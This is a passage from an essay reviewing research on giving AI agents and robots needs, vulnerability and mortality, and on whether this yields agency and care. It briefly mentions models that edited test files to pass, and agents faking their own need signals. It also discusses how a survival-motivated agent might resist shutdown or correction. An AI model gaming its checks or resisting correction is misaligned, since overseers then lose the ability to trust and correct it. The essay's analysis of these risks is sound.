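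Physical robots can have needs too. Electric motors heat up under load, and a robot that gets too hot has to shut down. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, added motor temperature to the reward of a four-legged robot. The robot ran for more than 27 minutes, compared with about 7 for a version trained without this change. But it learned only to spare its motors, not to look for shade or ask somebody for a rest.

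Two experiments tested vulnerability in AI systems without bodies. In *Need is All You Need*, the handwritten digits that a neural network recognises can raise or lower its learning rate. The network therefore has to recognise them correctly to keep working well, and this vulnerability helps it adapt when the meanings of the digits change. *Metabolic Self-Organization* gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a limited energy budget and deducted energy for every token it wrote. The model lasted about 20 steps when it wasn't told how much energy remained and more than 31 when it was. This result shows only that a model can ration its energy when told how much is left, although the paper concludes that vulnerability can give rise to agency. A person told how much battery their phone has left would also ration it, but that wouldn't make the phone part of their body.

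### Mortality and care

Two recent papers argue that AI needs much more pressure to stay alive. *AGI Needs Hunger* argues that current systems have no such internal pressure, and that general intelligence will require "artificial hunger", a demand for energy that the system must keep meeting. According to the paper, this would produce real agency, self-directed learning and even consciousness. It offers design guidelines and testable predictions, but no experiment. Its main argument is that all biological intelligence has had to cope with scarce energy. This has the same weakness as the argument that all intelligent animals have bodies.

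Christov-Moore, Juliani, Damasio and colleagues (2025) make a more detailed case in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They begin with the fact that an agent with a body is part of the world it acts on, so the world can damage the senses and limbs it uses to cope. Some damage is permanent, and death ends everything the agent could have done. An agent that has to survive in such a world should therefore keep its options open. This requires a good understanding of causes, which should carry over to unfamiliar situations. Other agents can increase or reduce these options, so helping them often benefits the agent, and in time it may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

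The steps that lead to understanding causes are plausible, though a digital agent that can lose money or customers also has reason to keep its options open. The step to caring about others is less convincing. An agent that helps others because they are useful has a reason to stop once they aren't, which matters a great deal in eldercare, one of the settings Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind. To solve this problem, they propose that useful partners become part of the agent's self, but they present no experiment in which this happens.

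In one line of experiments, agents get no reward for surviving and try only to keep their future actions and situations as varied as possible. Death would end all variety, so they avoid it. They head straight for food when their energy is low and wander the rest of the time. When the description of the world also included a pet's movements, the agent gave up some of its own freedom so that the pet could move around more, though someone had to decide that the pet's movements would count.

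The most direct test comes from Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. It is based on an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. In the simulation, one agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner who has none. Both have an energy level that drops from high to low with a probability of 10% at each step, and the run ends if either stays low for ten steps. The researchers tried four versions:

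| What the agent with the food had | Did it keep its partner fed? |
|---|---|
| Only its own need | No |
| A view of its partner's energy level | No |
| A drive that included half of its partner's drive | Yes, but it passed food more often than necessary |
| Both the view and the shared drive | Yes, mostly when its partner was low |

The results were similar when the agents could move around. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes an agent that fetched food for a partner too weak to move. In later tests, the agents didn't need direct access to each other's energy levels. An agent learned how its own expressions reflected its energy, then used this to estimate its partner's energy from its partner's expressions.

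The agent had needs and could observe its partner, but it didn't care for the partner until the researchers made the partner's hunger count as its own. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite this result in support of their view, because the successful agents had a self that extended to others. The result also counts against their view, because the researchers supplied that extension and it didn't grow out of vulnerability. On their account, helping should already have been worthwhile, since the partner's death ended the run for both agents.

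The reward formula may explain why it didn't. An agent that starts at its set point can never earn a positive total, because it can only lose reward by moving away from that point and regain it by returning. It therefore loses nothing if a run ends while it is well fed. The agent needed food but had no reason to go on living, so testing the effects of mortality probably requires a different reward. Christov-Moore and colleagues define a mortal agent as one that no outside reset can bring back, but Yoshida and Man restarted their simulation after every death, as nearly all such experiments do.

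### Whether a programmed need is just another reward

Mathematically, a programmed need is a reward like any other. The designer chooses its set points, just as the designer of a programming task chooses the tests, and the same learning algorithms work for both. Barandiaran and Almendros would say that an agent with programmed needs still has no norms of its own.

An agent with needs can still behave differently from one with an ordinary score to raise. A need such as hunger can be satisfied, so the agent stops eating and does something else, then eats again later without a new instruction. Having several needs also gives it a way to choose between tasks, which helps explain how an animal can change goals without being told to. A café agent with a target level for its stock of gloves would have stopped well short of 3,000, but so would an ordinary stock-control program.

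A more important difference is that fooling the signal doesn't satisfy a biological need. If an agent's hunger is a number in a file it can edit, it can set the number to 100 and stop looking for food, much as Redwood's models edited the test files. Animals can fool their hunger too, for instance with a sweetener that has no calories, but they keep losing weight. A biological need consists of a signal and a real condition behind it, and the condition gets worse whether or not the signal shows it. A walking robot's motor temperature works the same way, because a broken sensor doesn't stop the motor from overheating. The language model's energy budget was only a number that the experimenters counted down.

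This makes it fairly clear that needs don't require a body. A digital agent could rent its own computing power and lose access when its account is empty. It would then have a real condition to maintain without senses or limbs, and changing the balance recorded in its own notes wouldn't pay the bill. The agent would depend on a physical computer that somebody has to power and cool, but so does a spreadsheet. Neither this agent nor any of the robots would make its own parts, so the agent would still fall short of the first condition that Barandiaran and Almendros set.

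Death is harder to reproduce in software because an engineer can restart a program from a copy, and would have to delete every copy to make the program mortal. It is also unclear what an AI would learn from being mortal. No animal learns from its own death, so whatever makes animals avoid death must come mostly from evolution and from experiences they survived, such as pain. A simulated animal can die thousands of times and learn from each attempt, which seems a better way to learn to stay alive.

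### Survival as one difficult goal among others

Even if needs give people their goals, a machine might get the same benefits from another goal. Ma and Narayanan regard survival as only one difficult long-term goal among others. They have a good case. People risk their lives climbing mountains and go on hunger strike for a cause, so human agency isn't limited to staying alive. The review by Yoshida and colleagues mentions a proposal that people treat financial goals as set points, and evidence that the brain regulates social contact much as it regulates food intake. If money and company can work like hunger, what matters is how the goal works, and a machine could have a goal that works this way without having to keep itself alive.

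Unlike most assigned tasks, survival is never finished, keeps producing new problems, and is necessary for everything else the agent wants. But keeping a business going has nearly the same features, since a café that runs out of money closes. The Stockholm agent already has that goal, at least in its instructions, but it has no personal stake in the outcome. If it had to pay for its own computing out of the café's takings, it would have stopped running by now.

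Nobody knows whether such an agent would have managed the café better. It might have watched the napkins more closely, or it might have thought less about each order to save money, as the small language model did to save tokens. A cheap experiment could test this by giving two copies of an agent the same shop, tools and records, and taking computing time away from one of them whenever its shop lost money. If the two copies did equally well, that would be strong evidence against the stronger versions of the social-needs claim.

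Such an experiment calls for caution, because an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but think that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. An agent with any other long-term goal also has a reason to keep running, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. But its developers could in principle tell it that the goal no longer applies, which is harder to do with a need like hunger.

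### Which combinations exist

In the full version of the view, people become agents because a vulnerable body makes them depend on others. Agency would then require a body, social partners and needs. Researchers have built systems with most pairs of these.

| Combination | Closest example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Partners only | Language models that learn through self-play | Real stakes and lasting relationships |
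| Needs only | Language model with an energy budget | A real condition behind the number |
| Physical body only | Robots that learn to fold towels from recordings | Goals of their own |
| Simulated body and needs | Four-legged animal with two nutrients | Partners, language and tasks beyond foraging |
| Needs and partners | Food-sharing agents | More than a handful of possible actions |
| Physical body and needs | Robot that spares its motors | Partners and more than one need |
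| Physical body, needs and partners | Kismet | Learning |

Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the late 1990s, had programmed drives for company, toys and rest. Its face and voice prompted people to satisfy these drives, for example by playing with it when its drive for toys was unmet, much as an infant has to get a caregiver to fetch things. But Kismet's designers had largely worked out its responses in advance, whereas an infant has to discover which signals get results.

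A modern version would start with a robot that has several real needs, such as charging and repairs, and can meet them only with other people's help. It would have to learn from those people for months or years, remember how it had treated them, and be free to choose its own tasks in between. The components exist, since current models can hold a conversation and control a robot arm. However, a robot that relies on people being willing to charge it would be slow to train and of little use during that time, which may be why companies have preferred to build robots for specific chores, such as folding towels.
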